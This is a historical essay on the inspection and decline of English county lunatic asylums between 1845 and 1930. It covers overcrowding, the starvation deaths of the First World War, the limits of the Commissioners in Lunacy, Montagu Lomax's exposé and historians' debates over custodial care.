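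The new Board of Control, set up under the Mental Deficiency Act 1913, kept most of the Commissioners' leaders and also took on institutions for people with learning disabilities. The 1890 rules on admission and discharge stayed in force. In July 1914 the asylum doctors' professional body recommended reforms to remedy what it called "grave defects" in British psychiatry. War broke out a few weeks later, and the reforms were not carried out.

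### Heredity and pessimism

Doctors increasingly explained insanity as inherited, which made cure seem less likely. *From morality to madness* (1986) goes further, arguing that medicine came to treat immorality as a disease, that immoral people then flooded the asylums, and that those who ran them gave up on treatment. Hilton's evidence from the war years does not fit this account well. Families and infirmaries did sometimes send people they could no longer manage, but the asylums did not seek out the socially inconvenient, and they rarely held a woman merely for having an illegitimate child.

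The asylums' statistics on heredity are too inconsistent to prove much. *The Story of the Insane from Year to Year* (1899) reports that the Three Counties asylum in Bedfordshire attributed 101 of its 280 admissions in 1897 to heredity. Hull attributed 18 of 202 to it in 1899. In its 1904 figures, Earlswood attributed 23 cases to heredity and 16 to a shock or fright suffered by the mother. These numbers probably reflect what each superintendent believed and how hard he questioned the relatives.

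Pessimism may have mattered more than any particular theory, because a doctor who expected no improvement had less reason to look for it. At a London congress in 1913, the Baltimore psychiatrist Adolf Meyer was much more hopeful about treatment than his English colleagues. But theories of heredity did not always stop doctors from treating patients, and the wards had begun to fill decades earlier for reasons that had little to do with theory.

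### Life on the wards

By 1914 many English asylums had locked wards of fifty beds or more. Montagu Lomax, who worked as an asylum doctor during the First World War and later published an account of his work, thought the official staffing ratios too low for humane care. Hilton judges that these ratios barely allowed staff to learn every patient's name.

Patients spent much of the day working. The asylum for Cumberland and Westmorland, built around 1860, had workshops for joiners, plumbers, shoemakers and tailors on the men's side, and a wash-house and laundry for the women. In 1914, up to 90 per cent of patients in the most admired asylums had a daily occupation. They got no wages, although some workers at the Buckinghamshire asylum had bread and cheese at eleven in the morning. Work kept patients occupied and may have helped some recover. It also saved the asylum money, so a superintendent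 who discharged a good worker had to find a replacement.

Staff could lock a disturbed patient alone in a room, a practice they called seclusion. The Plymouth asylum, with about 250 patients, secluded twelve men and eight women in 1898 and used no mechanical restraint. *The Story of the Insane from Year to Year* (1899) approved of the Plymouth doctor's use of seclusion, calling it "this useful adjunct to other methods of treatment". From the 1870s doctors could also give chloral hydrate, and later paraldehyde, to quiet patients or make them sleep.

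Patients could write letters, but the superintendent controlled most of them. The 1890 Act required him to forward unopened any letter addressed to a minister, the Commissioners or the visiting committee, and gave him discretion over much of the rest. The Board of Control later threw away letters of complaint and registers of seclusion and restraint as obsolete, so it is hard to establish how superintendents used these powers.

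Crowded wards also spread disease. *Consumption in Asylums* (1899) reports that the death rate from tuberculosis of the lungs in asylums was four and a half times that of men aged 35 to 45, the group most at risk in the general population. According to *The Story of the Insane from Year to Year* (1901), the same disease caused 23 per cent of deaths at Worcester in 1899, and the superintendent blamed the crowding.

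Hilton adds that many staff were kind and dedicated, and that the records seldom mention it because managers took kindness for granted. Some minutes record presents from grateful former patients. But years of asylum routine could leave people less able to live anywhere else. Lomax called them "asylum-made lunatics", a phrase he took from the psychiatrist Henry Maudsley.

### The deaths of 1917 and 1918

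Early in 1915 the army took over nine public asylums as military hospitals, and their patients moved into the other 88. The national death rate had been 10 to 11 per cent of residents a year. It rose to 12.1 per cent in 1915, 12.6 per cent in 1916, 17.6 per cent in 1917 and more than 20 per cent in 1918.

To find out why, Crammer studied the Buckinghamshire asylum, where 67 patients died in 1914 and 257 in 1918. The asylum had once given each patient 64 ounces of bread a week. To save money, it cut the ration in late 1915 and again a year later, to 39 ounces. Crammer estimated that the official diet for male patients in 1916 came to about 1,580 calories a day, when scientists already thought a man needed at least 2,000. The diet for male staff came to more than 4,300. Deaths from tuberculosis, which kills underfed people more easily, rose from 8 in 1914 to 65 in 1918. Influenza killed 22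 people in 1918.

The asylum raised the bread ration to 84 ounces at the end of 1917, yet deaths peaked the following year. Crammer argues that slow starvation lowers resistance to infection over a long period, so deaths lag behind changes in diet. He also found that the asylums with the most deaths tended to spend less on food, but one of the asylums with the fewest deaths spent only 2s. 11d. per patient a week, less than several of those with the most.

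Doctors at the time disagreed about the cause of the deaths. *Mortality among the Insane* (1919) describes an exchange in *The Times* in which T. E. Knowles Stansfield blamed the loss of trained male attendants to the army and Robert Armstrong-Jones blamed the food. Stansfield said far more men than women had died. But Crammer found that men and women died in roughly equal numbers, even though almost all the missing staff had worked with men.

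Evidence from Scotland strengthens the case that a lack of food contributed to the English deaths. Scottish asylums weighed patients regularly and gave them an average of 2,660 calories a day, and their death rate reached only 14.6 per cent in 1918. Both countries were at war, so the war alone does not explain the English deaths.

For a few years, a high death rate reduced the asylum population, which discharges had not done. The number of people officially recorded as insane in England and Wales fell by more than 3,000 in each of 1915 and 1916, according to *Lunacy in 1916* (1918). Once the death rate returned to normal, the wards filled again. By 1925 the public asylums held only 105 fewer people than in 1914.

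## Why did the visitors and inspectors not stop it?

By the start of 1916 the Board of Control could see that asylum patients were dying faster than before the war. According to Crammer, its members connected this with wartime conditions but could not identify the cause, so they had no remedy to recommend. Yet inspectors had a legal duty to ask about the paupers' diet at every county asylum, and the Buckinghamshire asylum had just cut its bread ration. Asylum overseers often knew that something was wrong but did not know enough about it, or could not get anyone to act.

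### The committee's visit

Mellett looked at the book in which magistrates recorded their visits to the Lancaster asylum in the 1830s. Usually one man came, wrote a single line such as "All appears in good order", and left. Very occasionally three or four came. Mellett thinks local inspection changed little after 1845. Lay visitors were unlikely to criticise a superintendent unless he overspent.

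*Bethlem Hospital in 1852*, a magazine article, gives a fuller picture of a lay committee. Bethlem, London's old charitable asylum, had governors instead of magistrates. The committee walked round the wards once or twice a month, when the staff had everything ready for them. Sometimes the treasurer went alone on the committee's behalf. He never saw a patient without an attendant present, and he did not expect to hear more complaints if he saw patients alone. He asked them nothing in particular and listened to whatever the attendants chose to tell him. Nobody at Bethlem seems to have had the job of receiving complaints.

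The Commissioners in Lunacy could not check on the governors, because Bethlem's friends in the House of Lords had exempted it from inspection in 1845. *Bethlem Hospital* (1852) describes how the Commissioners, after hearing repeated allegations, got the Home Secretary's permission to investigate and questioned doctors, attendants, governors and patients on oath. *The Commissioners in Lunacy's Report on Bethlem Hospital* concludes that attendants had treated one woman harshly, that the medical officers had neglected her, and that her bedding and clothing were so poor that they endangered her life. A male patient left the hospital wasted and bruised, saying that attendants had squeezed his throat, and died within days. The governors had presumably seen some of these patients on their rounds.

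### The Commissioners' visit

The Commissioners travelled the provinces in pairs, a doctor with a barrister, for about eight months of each year. They hoped to surprise the people they inspected, but often failed. James Wilkes, a Commissioner who had once run the Staffordshire asylum, admitted to a parliamentary Select Committee in 1877 that when several institutions were close together, some were bound to hear that inspectors were in the area. The head of a licensed house in South Wales had cheerfully told the inspectors that one of his attendants saw them arrive at Neath station, which gave the house time to prepare.

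At a county asylum the Commissioners checked the admission certificates and case books, asked about restraint and seclusion, and walked through the wards to see the patients. They seldom saw those out working on the farm. In principle they interviewed patients they thought suitable in private and heard the more persistent complainers in public, but Mellett found that they had little contact with individuals in the public asylums. The psychiatrist John Bucknill pointed out that quiet patients who were nearly well had the most to gain from an interview but were the least likely to ask for one. Meeting patients was also risky. A patient at Fisherton House in Salisbury killed the Commissioner Robert Lutwidge by driving a nail through his skull.

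The Commissioners then wrote up their findings, and the asylum printed their remarks in its annual report. York (2009) found in *Suicide, Lunacy and the Asylum in Nineteenth-Century England* that the Commissioners' own annual reports soon became formulaic, repeating the same topics and phrases every year. At Lancaster in 1886, two Commissioners wrote that the asylum had so many patients that no superintendent could easily remember each one. They thought the case books gave some evidence of proper attention to individuals, "as far as we had time to examine them".

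The next step depended on the visiting committee. In 1857 the Commissioners found that the Worcestershire asylum had no regular night watch. Attendants took turns to sit up until midnight, and after that nobody was on duty unless a patient was very ill. This was dangerous because suicidal patients were hardest to protect at night. A year later the women's side had a night nurse, who also had other duties, and the Commissioners wrote that they hoped for a similar watch on the men's side. The men got a full-time night attendant in 1861. The Commissioners kept asking for a second on each side, and the asylum appointed one for the men by 1874 and one for the women by 1876, nineteen years after the Commissioners had found no regular watch.

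The delay was sometimes the Commissioners' fault. The law required a visit every year, but they inspected Prestwich asylum, near Manchester, on 5 March 1875 and did not return until 29 September 1876, almost nineteen months later.

### How much time did each patient get?

The Commission began with six paid inspectors and, according to Mellett's list of appointments, still had six in 1900. Over the same period, the number of patients in county and borough asylums rose tenfold.

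The table divides the number of those patients by six. It also estimates how long two inspectors could have given each patient in an asylum of average size. The estimate assumes that they stayed for two days and spent seven hours a day, the length of their office day in London, only seeing patients together on the wards. These assumptions are generous because the inspectors also had to check the kitchens, buildings and books.

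| Year | Patients per paid Commissioner | Patients in an average asylum | Time per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1850 | 1,190 | – | – |
| 1857 | 2,385 | 387 | 2 min 10 s |
| 1862 | 3,276 | – | – |
| 1900 | 12,334 | 937 | 54 s |
| 1914 | – | 1,088 | 46 s |

At Colney Hatch, which had 2,561 patients in 1929, the same two days would have allowed twenty seconds per patient. These figures leave out the hospitals, licensed houses and workhouses. If those and patients living singly in private homes are included, each Commissioner was responsible for about 4,400 people in 1847 and 6,600 in 1862.

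*Further Report of the Commissioners in Lunacy to the Lord Chancellor*, an 1847 review, quotes the Commissioners as saying that in their first eighteen months each had, on average, visited 409 places, seen 17,749 patients and travelled 10,776 miles. Mellett gives the same figures as totals for all six men, probably by mistake, because he also reports 492 visits to workhouses alone in the same period. If each man had worked 250 seven-hour days a year and done nothing but see patients, he could have given each patient just under nine minutes. In practice he also had to travel, write reports and attend some of the 107 board meetings.

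The early inspectors may have had time for a short conversation with many patients, but the later ones had time only to look at them. Hilton (2022) takes her title from a claim to have seen every patient in one day, *I have to-day seen all the 671 patients in residence in this institution*. Seeing 671 people in a seven-hour day allows an average of less than forty seconds each.

The Commissioners' time was also badly distributed. Parliament had worried most about houses run for profit, and the law required six visits a year to each licensed house in London, four by a pair of inspectors and two by one alone. Wilkes estimated in 1877 that the London circuits took about four months of the year. In 1862 those houses held 2,132 patients, about 8 per cent of everyone in an asylum, hospital or licensed house. The county and borough asylums held 75 per cent, but the law required only one visit a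 year to each.

A thorough investigation took far longer than a visit. The inquiries into Haydock Lodge, a licensed house in Lancashire, occupied four Commissioners for eighteen days, and the reports took another ten. The Commission could manage only a few investigations of this kind, but when it did carry one out, as at Bethlem, it found out a great deal.

### Inspecting one's own work

Visiting committees could be lenient towards the asylums they managed. In 1863 the Commissioners wanted action against an attendant at Lancaster who had used undue force on a patient who died, but the magistrates would not go beyond a mild reprimand. In 1866 a man at the Staffordshire asylum hanged himself from the window bars while the night attendant slept. The committee investigated, took the attendant's good record into account, and let him keep his job after a caution, a small fine and the loss of his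 wages during his suspension.

*Story of the Insane from Year to Year* (1907) says it is "beyond doubt" that official visitors should take no part in running a hospital, and describes a system in which they do as absurd. The passage is about Tasmania, but every county asylum in England worked in much the same way.

Still, the committees' double role as managers and inspectors cannot be the main explanation, because the Commissioners did not manage any asylum and overlooked many of the same things. The committees also had a reason to look for some faults, since they would have to answer for a scandal or an expensive lawsuit. Their double role probably did more harm after someone had found a fault than before, because the people who had appointed the staff also decided whether to punish them.

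### Powers that inspectors lacked, and powers they did not use

Sometimes the Commissioners' lack of power was plainly the problem. In 1850 they urged the magistrates at Devizes not to renew the licence of Belle Vue House, which they had repeatedly found defective. The chairman of the magistrates did not answer their letter, and the magistrates renewed the licence that year and the next.

But the Commissioners were also reluctant to use the powers they had. In their first year they thought only one licence in the country deserved to be revoked. Wilkes told a Select Committee in 1859 that refusing to renew a licence would reduce many families "to absolute beggary". He said an inspector might shrug at what a sad place a house was, but could not ruin an owner who had committed no offence. He admitted that the Commissioners had been too lenient and had relied on persuasion "till I have lost all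 patience".

The same thing happened with the workhouses. Under an Act of 1862, relieving officers could be fined for failing to report a pauper lunatic to a magistrate. Many ignored the Act and took people straight to the workhouse. The Commissioners could prosecute these officers but seldom did, because convictions were hard to get and they thought it did little good to punish an officer for obeying the guardians who employed him. *The State of Lunacy in England* reports that the Act also let two Commissioners order a patient's removal from a workhouse to an asylum. The Commissioners had high hopes for this power, but Mellett found that the guardians went on keeping some of the insane in workhouses.

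The argument for persuasion was sensible. The 1847 review praised the Commissioners for not turning suggestions into orders too quickly, because people convinced of a change were less likely to evade it. Six inspectors who came once a year also needed the goodwill of staff who were there every day. In Worcestershire persuasion did eventually work, but it took nineteen years to get a night watch. Stronger powers might have shortened that delay if the Commissioners had been willing to use them.

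### What the inspectors could see

The Commissioners reported what they could count, and their annual report grew from 49 pages in 1850 to 140 pages of description and 303 of statistical appendices in 1879. The appendices covered everything from suicides to the cost of maintenance. Asylum doctors compiled much of this without extra pay, so the inspectors relied on the people they inspected for many of their figures. The Commissioners also declined to draw more than "the most plain and obvious deduction" from the numbers. Bucknill complained that the early reports had contained real medical thinking, which had since "drowned in the flood of official duty".

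Restraint was easy to count because staff had to record it. Once inspectors and the public began to judge asylums by how rarely they tied patients up, superintendents had a reason to find another way to keep patients quiet. Many turned to drugs, and from about 1870 they gave chloral hydrate so freely that one psychiatrist called it "the spoilt child of psychological medicine". York's case notes include a woman at the Leicestershire asylum in 1875 who took it every night and slept and ate better as a result. Other patients got it mainly because they disturbed the ward.

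Doctors argued openly about drugging patients to control them. George Savage wrote that those who drugged patients into submission were no better and no worse than those who had strapped them down. York points out that an asylum could drug its patients heavily while its registers of restraint and seclusion made it look like a model of humane treatment. The case books recorded the drugs but rarely show whether the doctor meant to help the patient or to make the night staff's work easier. A Commissioner with less than a minute per patient would have found this at least as hard to judge.

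The inspectors could notice subtler problems when they read the records closely. In the 1840s they examined the asylum at Lincoln, where Conolly had gone to learn about non-restraint. Three physicians took charge of the patients in rotation, a month at a time, and disagreed about almost everything. On 30 August one prescribed daily porter for sixteen patients and wine for another. Two days later his successor stopped the wine and twelve of the porter orders. The governors had forbidden opiates to make patients sleep, and they let 311 strangers tour the wards in one month. The Commissioners objected to all of this, and the governors sent them what the 1847 review calls "a most flippant reply".

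The inspectors missed the starvation of 1916 even though food was easy to inspect, so a focus on clean floors and full plates does not fully explain their failure. They could read an official diet sheet, but they also needed to know how much energy the diet provided and whether the patients were losing weight. The Scottish asylums weighed their patients regularly and were better placed to notice starvation.

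### Patients as witnesses

The patients knew more about the wards than anyone except the attendants. Hilton finds that in the 1920s hospital authorities and official committees usually ignored what patients and former patients said about their treatment. People assumed that a mental disorder affected every part of a person's judgment, so a complaint about rough handling could look like another symptom. The authorities were also defensive.

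Inspectors had some reason to doubt patients' complaints, because some patients did have delusions of persecution and there was no quick way to tell which complaints were true. Wilkes told the 1877 committee that Commissioners could not judge whether someone was sane just by talking to him, although a talk was the only contact they had. But an inspector could find out whether an attendant had hurt a patient without settling whether the patient was sane. At Bethlem the Commissioners took patients' evidence on oath and compared it with other evidence. One patient said that attendants had squeezed his throat, and both a former keeper and the marks on his neck confirmed his story.

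The Commission was not always careful. In 1880 a woman in a private asylum asked it to release her. Its secretary told her that it would not intervene, because her brother could take her out whenever he liked. Her brother had put her there, and he seems to have had a financial motive.

Later inquiries could also clear the staff on patients' evidence. *Notes and Comments* describes how Sir Frederick Willis, the chairman of the Board of Control, and two colleagues investigated Long Grove hospital in Epsom after a former police inspector named Cox accused its attendants of brutality. The attendants denied it, and several patients and former patients said they had never seen any. The investigators concluded that Cox was honest but mistaken. They may well have been right, and the former patients' evidence deserves more weight than that of patients who still depended on the attendants. But the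 Board was judging a hospital that it had been responsible for inspecting.

### What inspection achieved

The asylums would probably have been worse without the Commissioners. York's best evidence for this concerns suicide. When a patient killed himself, the asylum had to send the Commission a notice of death, a full account of the circumstances and the verdict of any inquest. The Commissioners wrote back if anything was missing or seemed odd. After a man at Hanwell got hold of a knife in 1861, they asked how he got it and remarked that staff could prevent this by counting the knives after each meal. They pressed asylums to put up gas brackets too weak to bear a person's weight, to give attendants written warnings about suicidal patients, and to install clocks that recorded whether the night staff had made their rounds.

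These were small, practical measures, and many asylums adopted them. In about 1850, when many asylums had given up mechanical restraint, the Commissioners counted eight suicides in a year among at least 15,000 asylum patients, or roughly one in 1,900. They gave asylum staff most of the credit for the low number. Not every suggestion produced a change. After a third patient drowned in the reservoir at Lancaster, the Commissioners inspected it in 1867 and proposed making it small enough to cover. A year later nobody had found a workable way to make it safe.

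Mechanical restraint also remained less common than in some other places. In 1907 the asylum in Tasmania, with 466 patients, had restrained 64 of them for a total of 163,222 hours in a year. The British journalist who reported this thought it was probably more than in all the asylums of Great Britain combined. Reforming superintendents such as Hill and Conolly deserve much of the credit, but the Commissioners asked about restraint on every visit and made it harder for an asylum to return to it unnoticed.

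The Commissioners probably achieved most in the private houses, where they had a say over licences. In 1854, after a suicide at the Infirmary Asylum in Norwich, they began criminal proceedings against an attendant and recommended that the Lord Chancellor revoke the licence. Nicholas Hervey, in a history of the Commission quoted by York, counts control of the private asylums among its major achievements and says that it made a "very considerable inroad" into gross malpractice. Mellett is less impressed, and describes a board with moral authority but little real power. They disagree partly about which institutions matter most. The Commissioners did well against cruelty, filth and neglect in small houses, but much less well against the gradual overcrowding of large public asylums.

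Crowding was especially hard for the Commissioners to oppose because they believed that insane people belonged in asylums. They spent years urging parishes to send patients there, and the parishes that agreed added to the numbers in wards that the Commissioners later criticised for being too full.

### The critics outside

The most persistent outside critics in the early years were former patients. In July 1845 a group of them and their supporters founded the Alleged Lunatics' Friend Society. Its honorary secretary was John Perceval, the son of an assassinated prime minister, who had spent three years in two expensive private asylums and was treated brutally in one of them. The Society funded itself and never had many more than sixty members. Over about twenty years it took up the cases of at least seventy patients.

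The Alleged Lunatics' Friend Society could reach people the inspectors missed. Patients at Bethlem asked it for help, and its members persuaded the Home Secretary to let the Commissioners in. In 1857 Charles Verity, a convict moved from prison to the Northampton asylum, told John Perceval, a member of the society, about abuses in the ward for disturbed patients. The Commissioners investigated, found the charges of cruelty proved, and reported that the attendants responsible had lost their jobs. In both cases the inspectors acted well after an independent group told them where to look.

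The Society had little public support. *The Times* suggested in 1846 that the founders were mainly concerned with protecting themselves. The Society also annoyed possible allies by defending local control against the Commissioners and by attacking moral treatment, which Perceval called "repression by mildness and coaxing". Its campaign helped bring about the Select Committee of 1859, but Parliament did not act on the committee's recommendations, and the Society faded in the 1860s.

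By then the public was worried instead about sane people being confined. Birkbeck's *Wrongful confinement* describes how *The Times* attacked private asylums in August 1858 over four cases of people detained while allegedly sane. The best-known case was that of Rosina Bulwer Lytton, whose husband, a novelist and politician, had her confined after she embarrassed him in public. She was free again within three weeks. Wilkie Collins and Charles Reade soon published popular novels about sane people locked up in asylums.

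Louisa Lowe, who led the Lunacy Law Reform Association, later accused individual Commissioners of protecting the asylum owners. Public concern over personal liberty also led to the Select Committee of 1877, where Wilkes admitted that houses often knew when he was coming. Mellett concludes from the evidence to the two committees that the Commissioners were "smug rather than corrupt". But there were worse episodes, as in 1873, when Commissioner John Cleaton gave what Mellett calls a blatantly dishonest report on the illegal committal of a sane woman in Manchester.

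The outcry led to stronger laws, above all the Lunacy Act 1890. These addressed the fear behind it by making it harder to lock up a sane person with money, but they did little for a pauper who was ill and had spent ten years on a crowded ward. Mellett thinks public opinion shaped the lunacy laws more than anything the Commissioners had learned from their visits.

### Montagu Lomax at Prestwich

Montagu Lomax was a retired general practitioner who went to work in asylums during the First World War to replace doctors who had joined the army. After a short time in Lincolnshire, he worked at Prestwich from 1917 to 1919. In 1921 he published *The Experiences of an Asylum Doctor*. Bury New Road, a local history website, quotes him as saying it was his "bounden duty" to draw public attention to the evils he had seen.

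Harding (1990), in *Not Worth Powder and Shot*, summarises Lomax's charge as one of inhuman, custodial conditions that worked against treatment. Lomax described the asylum's daily running, including its understaffing and the deadening effect of its routine, which an inspector could hardly discover in a day or two. He had been there for two years, and as a retired man he had no career in the asylums to protect. Even so, according to *Montagu Lomax* (2021), a biographical article, his own profession castigated him and he suffered financial hardship as a result.

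The newspapers took up the book at once. According to WordDisk's online encyclopedia entry, *The Experiences of an Asylum Doctor*, MPs were asking questions in Parliament within ten days. The authorities denied the charges, and then a Ministry of Health committee held an inquiry. The best account of what followed is by a campaigner, Barbara Ayrton Gould, organising secretary of the National Society for Lunacy Reform. In *Asylum Reform*, Gould (1923) says that Willis, the chairman of the Board of Control, convened the committee himself. Lomax refused to appear before it because he thought its membership biased it towards the official view. It reported without him and found, in her summary, that his charges were unfounded and that little beyond a few details needed to change.

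Soon afterwards the Board of Control sent a circular to the clerks of the visiting committees, urging improvements. Gould said these were the reforms Lomax had proposed, and that the Board would hardly have needed to ask for them if he had been wrong. She was a partisan, and a board can recommend improvements without accepting that conditions are inhuman. But Harding's evidence supports her main point. He gained access to confidential papers and found that senior officials at the Ministry of Health had privately called the book "temperate" and "well founded", and saw it as a chance to win public support for reforms they thought long overdue.

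The officials may not have been neutral either. According to the encyclopedia entry, the Ministry wanted to take over the Board of Control's services, and evidence of the Board's failures would have helped its case. Even so, senior people in government privately accepted much of what the official inquiry had rejected. They had needed a public outcry before they could act on it, and neither the Board's inspections nor the visiting committees' reports had produced one.

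Change was slow after that. *Petty Tyranny and Soulless Discipline*, a summary of Hilton's work on 1918 to 1930 by the Birkbeck research centre CIRMH, describes improvements as patchy and blames fearful leaders who clung to rigid routines because they thought them safe. A Royal Commission on Lunacy and Mental Disorder began work in 1924 under the lawyer Hugh Macmillan. Its 1926 report recommended that doctors be able to treat people early and use certification only as a last resort, which asylum doctors had been requesting since before the war.

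The Mental Treatment Act 1930 put much of this into law. It allowed public hospitals to admit voluntary patients and to treat some people temporarily without certifying them, and it let local authorities pay for outpatient clinics. These changes helped people who had just become ill, but the Act did much less for the long-stay patients Lomax had written about. It also left the visiting committees inspecting the hospitals they managed.

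## Is "decay" the right word for what happened?

"Decay" implies that the asylums were once in good condition. Some people doubted this early on. In October 1850, five years after Parliament required every county to provide an asylum, a medical writer admitted in *English County Lunatic Asylums* that they too often became "mere houses of detention", although he still thought of them as hospitals. Historians have argued since the 1950s over whether the asylums gradually became custodial or were mainly custodial from the start.

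### Progress, control and the Poor Law

Kathleen Jones, whose work shaped the subject from the 1950s, told the story mainly through changes in the law. Murphy describes her account as one of progress held back by "backsliding, misunderstandings and incompetence". On this view the founders' promises were sincere, and bad laws and tight budgets kept the asylums from honouring them. The Lunacy Act 1890 fits this account well, because it stopped poor people from getting help early. So does Lancaster, where the magistrates would not pay for enough supervision after Gaskell left.

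Michel Foucault and Andrew Scull both thought control was part of the asylums from the beginning, but for different reasons. For Foucault, the kindness at York was itself a method of control, so there was no innocent period from which the asylums could decay. Scull, a sociologist, gave an economic explanation in *Museums of Madness* (1979). As the market economy spread, families found it harder to keep a relative who could not work, and the asylums took in the people they gave up. Doctors with an insecure place in their profession gained standing by running the asylums.

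Some evidence supports the part about families. Bartlett (1998), in *The Asylum, the Workhouse, and the Voice of the Insane Poor*, notes that workhouses held about twice as many able-bodied men on 1 January, when farm work was scarce, as on 1 July. Poor households evidently had little to spare for anyone who could not earn. Sending a father to the asylum also let his wife and children claim relief at home, whereas the workhouse might take in the whole family.

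Other parts of Scull's argument have held up less well. Murphy notes that magistrates built most of the first county asylums in rural areas, not in the new industrial towns. Building one depended on whether a few determined men, such as a group of Tory landowners in Devon or the brewer Whitbread in Bedford, could raise the money. Parishes in east London had been sending insane paupers to institutions since long before 1800. Leonard Smith found that the earliest county asylums were usually smaller than the private madhouses that already took paupers, and had to compete with them on price. When Colney Hatch opened in 1851, London's poor law unions were so slow to fill it that the magistrates had to cut the charge.

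Doctors also had less influence over admissions than Scull's account suggests. Wright's *Getting Out of the Asylum in the Nineteenth-Century* compares early asylums in Lincoln, Edinburgh, South Carolina and Baden. Lay boards controlled admission at all four and gave their doctors very different amounts of authority, yet all four became overcrowded.

Bartlett, Joseph Melling, Bill Forsythe and others treat the county asylum as a branch of the Poor Law. Families, relieving officers, guardians and magistrates bargained over where each person should go, and in Devon and east London they argued largely about how dangerous the person was. Murphy thinks money often decided the matter. From 1867 London's unions could charge asylum places to a common fund, and once the four-shilling grant was added, a place cost the local guardians almost nothing. Ellis found that the grant had little effect in Yorkshire,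 but Yorkshire did not have London's common fund.

Murphy also argues that institutions grew larger and cheaper as control of the money moved further from the people who knew the patients. On Christmas Day 1807, a parish beadle from the City of London visited the private "pauper farm" where his parish lodged a handful of people who could not look after themselves. He found the accommodation very bad, asked some neighbouring parishes where they sent their paupers, and within a month or two had moved his own to a house in Bethnal Green. He could do this because he had only a few people to move and the parish could take its money elsewhere. Later, guardians who had to use the county asylum lost most of that freedom.

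This research changes the explanation for what happened but does not make the outcome look much better. Wright rejects the idea that doctors drove the confinement but still calls the asylums a disaster by their own supporters' standards.

### Who left, and who stayed for life

The asylums did not have total control over their patients, since they plainly could not decide who came in. *Fit Objects for an Asylum* (Burt, 2003) found that the Hampshire County Asylum seems never to have refused a patient whose papers were in order, even when it was full.

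Burt built a database of all 8,704 admissions to the Hampshire asylum between 1852 and 1899. The table adds up her figures for men and women and covers all but four of these admissions. "Left alive" includes people who moved to another asylum or a workhouse.

| Length of stay | Admissions | Left alive | Died there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 year | 4,267 | 2,611 | 1,656 |
| 1 to 3 years | 1,477 | 727 | 750 |
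| 3 to 10 years | 1,531 | 525 | 1,006 |
| 10 to 20 years | 728 | 207 | 521 |
| Over 20 years | 697 | 143 | 554 |

About half of all stays lasted a year or less, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that asylums locked people up for life. But nearly two in five of those short stays ended in death, so only 30 per cent of admissions ended with the patient leaving alive within a year. Another 8 per cent lasted more than twenty years, and only eight of those 697 patients left as recovered. Women did better than men, with 39 per cent of their admissions ending in recovery and 46 per cent in death, compared with 28 and 58 per cent for men.

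These figures count admissions, and some people were admitted more than once. Helen Townsend entered the asylum eight times between 1873 and 1897 and three times after that, and died there in 1912, aged fifty-nine. The 8,704 admissions to the Hampshire asylum in these years were of 7,497 people, about 60 per cent of whom died there.

The long stays also took up nearly all the beds. The half of admissions that ended within a year (the first row of the table) accounted for at most about 9 per cent of all the time that patients spent in the asylum, and probably nearer 5 per cent. The 9 per cent figure assumes that each of these patients stayed as long as their category in Burt's data allows (one month, six months or a year), and that everyone else stayed for the shortest time possible.

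Other asylums had broadly similar results. The discharge figures in Wright's study of Buckinghamshire from 1853 to 1872, *The discharge of pauper lunatics from county asylums in mid-Victorian England* (1999), imply that about 37 per cent of patients left alive in their first year. Chu, van Santen and Harbishettar (2018), in *Views from an asylum*, examined the records of fifty patients at the Northampton General Lunatic Asylum between 1838 and 1938. Thirty returned to the community, and only fifteen stayed more than a year. These results are more encouraging, but fifty patients over a hundred years is a very small sample.

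Patients who did not recover quickly seldom recovered at all. At the Monmouthshire asylum in 1899, the superintendent reckoned that 87 per cent of recoveries were among patients who had been there less than a year, according to *The Story of the Insane from Year to Year*. In Hampshire the proportion was 74 per cent.

Families could sometimes get a relative out. John Manley, who ran the Hampshire asylum for thirty years, complained that the visiting committee gave them too much say, and that patients came back worse as a result. In 1854 the husband of a patient named Sarah Neal won her release by making a scene at a committee meeting, but she was back in the asylum two years later. William Neal, apparently no relation, applied regularly for his wife Hannah's release from 1857 to 1862. Burt cites him as an example of relatives who eventually got their way against medical advice. But he had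 to keep applying for five years, which shows a good deal of control over discharge, even if it was not total.

A University of Exeter history of the Devon asylum likewise finds that families often played the main part in a discharge, and that the asylum was not a dumping ground for unwanted relatives. It adds that discharge depended on having a family able and willing to take the patient back. The Hampshire asylum would not discharge anyone who had nowhere to go.

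Sometimes the doctors and the patient agreed on discharge, but the patient still had to wait. In July 1875 officials sent a Portsmouth prostitute, Emily Harvey, to the Hampshire asylum. Manley saw no sign of insanity in her. She stayed for five weeks because the committee met only once a fortnight and often put off its decisions. The asylum then recorded her as "recovered".

### What patients could do inside

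Bartlett's evidence comes from the casebooks of the Leicestershire and Rutland asylum, which some people tried hard to enter. The staff suspected one woman, Francis Kirk, of faking her symptoms, and she stayed for two and a half months, through much of the winter. Robert Capenhurst said he had once attempted suicide so that the workhouse would have to send him elsewhere. Many patients arrived underfed and in rags. The asylum had a brass band, weekly dances and outings to the circus.

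It was also more open than "total control" suggests. About 17 per cent of patients (67) could walk outside the grounds alone in 1866. When someone robbed an old patient of twenty-five shillings on a nearby road, the managers improved the street lighting and let the walks continue. The superintendent's journal records only twenty-six escapes or attempted escapes between 1853 and 1870, although one boy got out by jumping over a wall.

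Other patients hated the place. Catherine Conroy threatened to sue all the guardians for depriving her of her liberty. Frances Garfoot, who had been there before, ran away from home when he heard he was to go back. In 1867 a crowd in Leicester stopped a relieving officer from taking a man to the Birmingham asylum. Families could visit only once a fortnight, whereas the local workhouse let old and infirm inmates have visitors two afternoons a week.

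Bartlett acknowledges a weakness in his source, the asylum casebooks. Staff wrote them, and the magistrates and Commissioners read them, so the writers had good reason to record grateful patients. One entry praises Eliza Mosebey for working hard as soon as she was strong enough. She may have been grateful, hoping to stay, trying to prove that she was fit to leave or, as Bartlett adds, just bored.

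In *Negotiating the Asylum*, Mullen (2019) uses Lancaster casebooks from 1840 to 1915 to examine how patients responded to authority. She divides their behaviour into resistance, coping and engagement. Patients resisted by complaining, refusing to work, rejecting the doctors' opinions, escaping and attacking people. Coping included managing how they appeared to the staff and dealing with separation from home. Some engaged with the asylum willingly by seeking refuge there, asking for treatment or upholding its rules. Mullen also studied plans, photographs and surviving objects, and argues that patients found their own uses for rooms and things the asylum had arranged to control them.

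Mullen mainly disputes Scull's claim that moral treatment taught patients to adopt the values of their middle-class doctors. She finds little evidence in his work that patients did so. The doctors also treated patients as unable to govern themselves, but had to let them practise governing themselves because otherwise none could have gone home. Mullen concludes that patients helped to shape the asylum along with doctors, reformers and the Poor Law.

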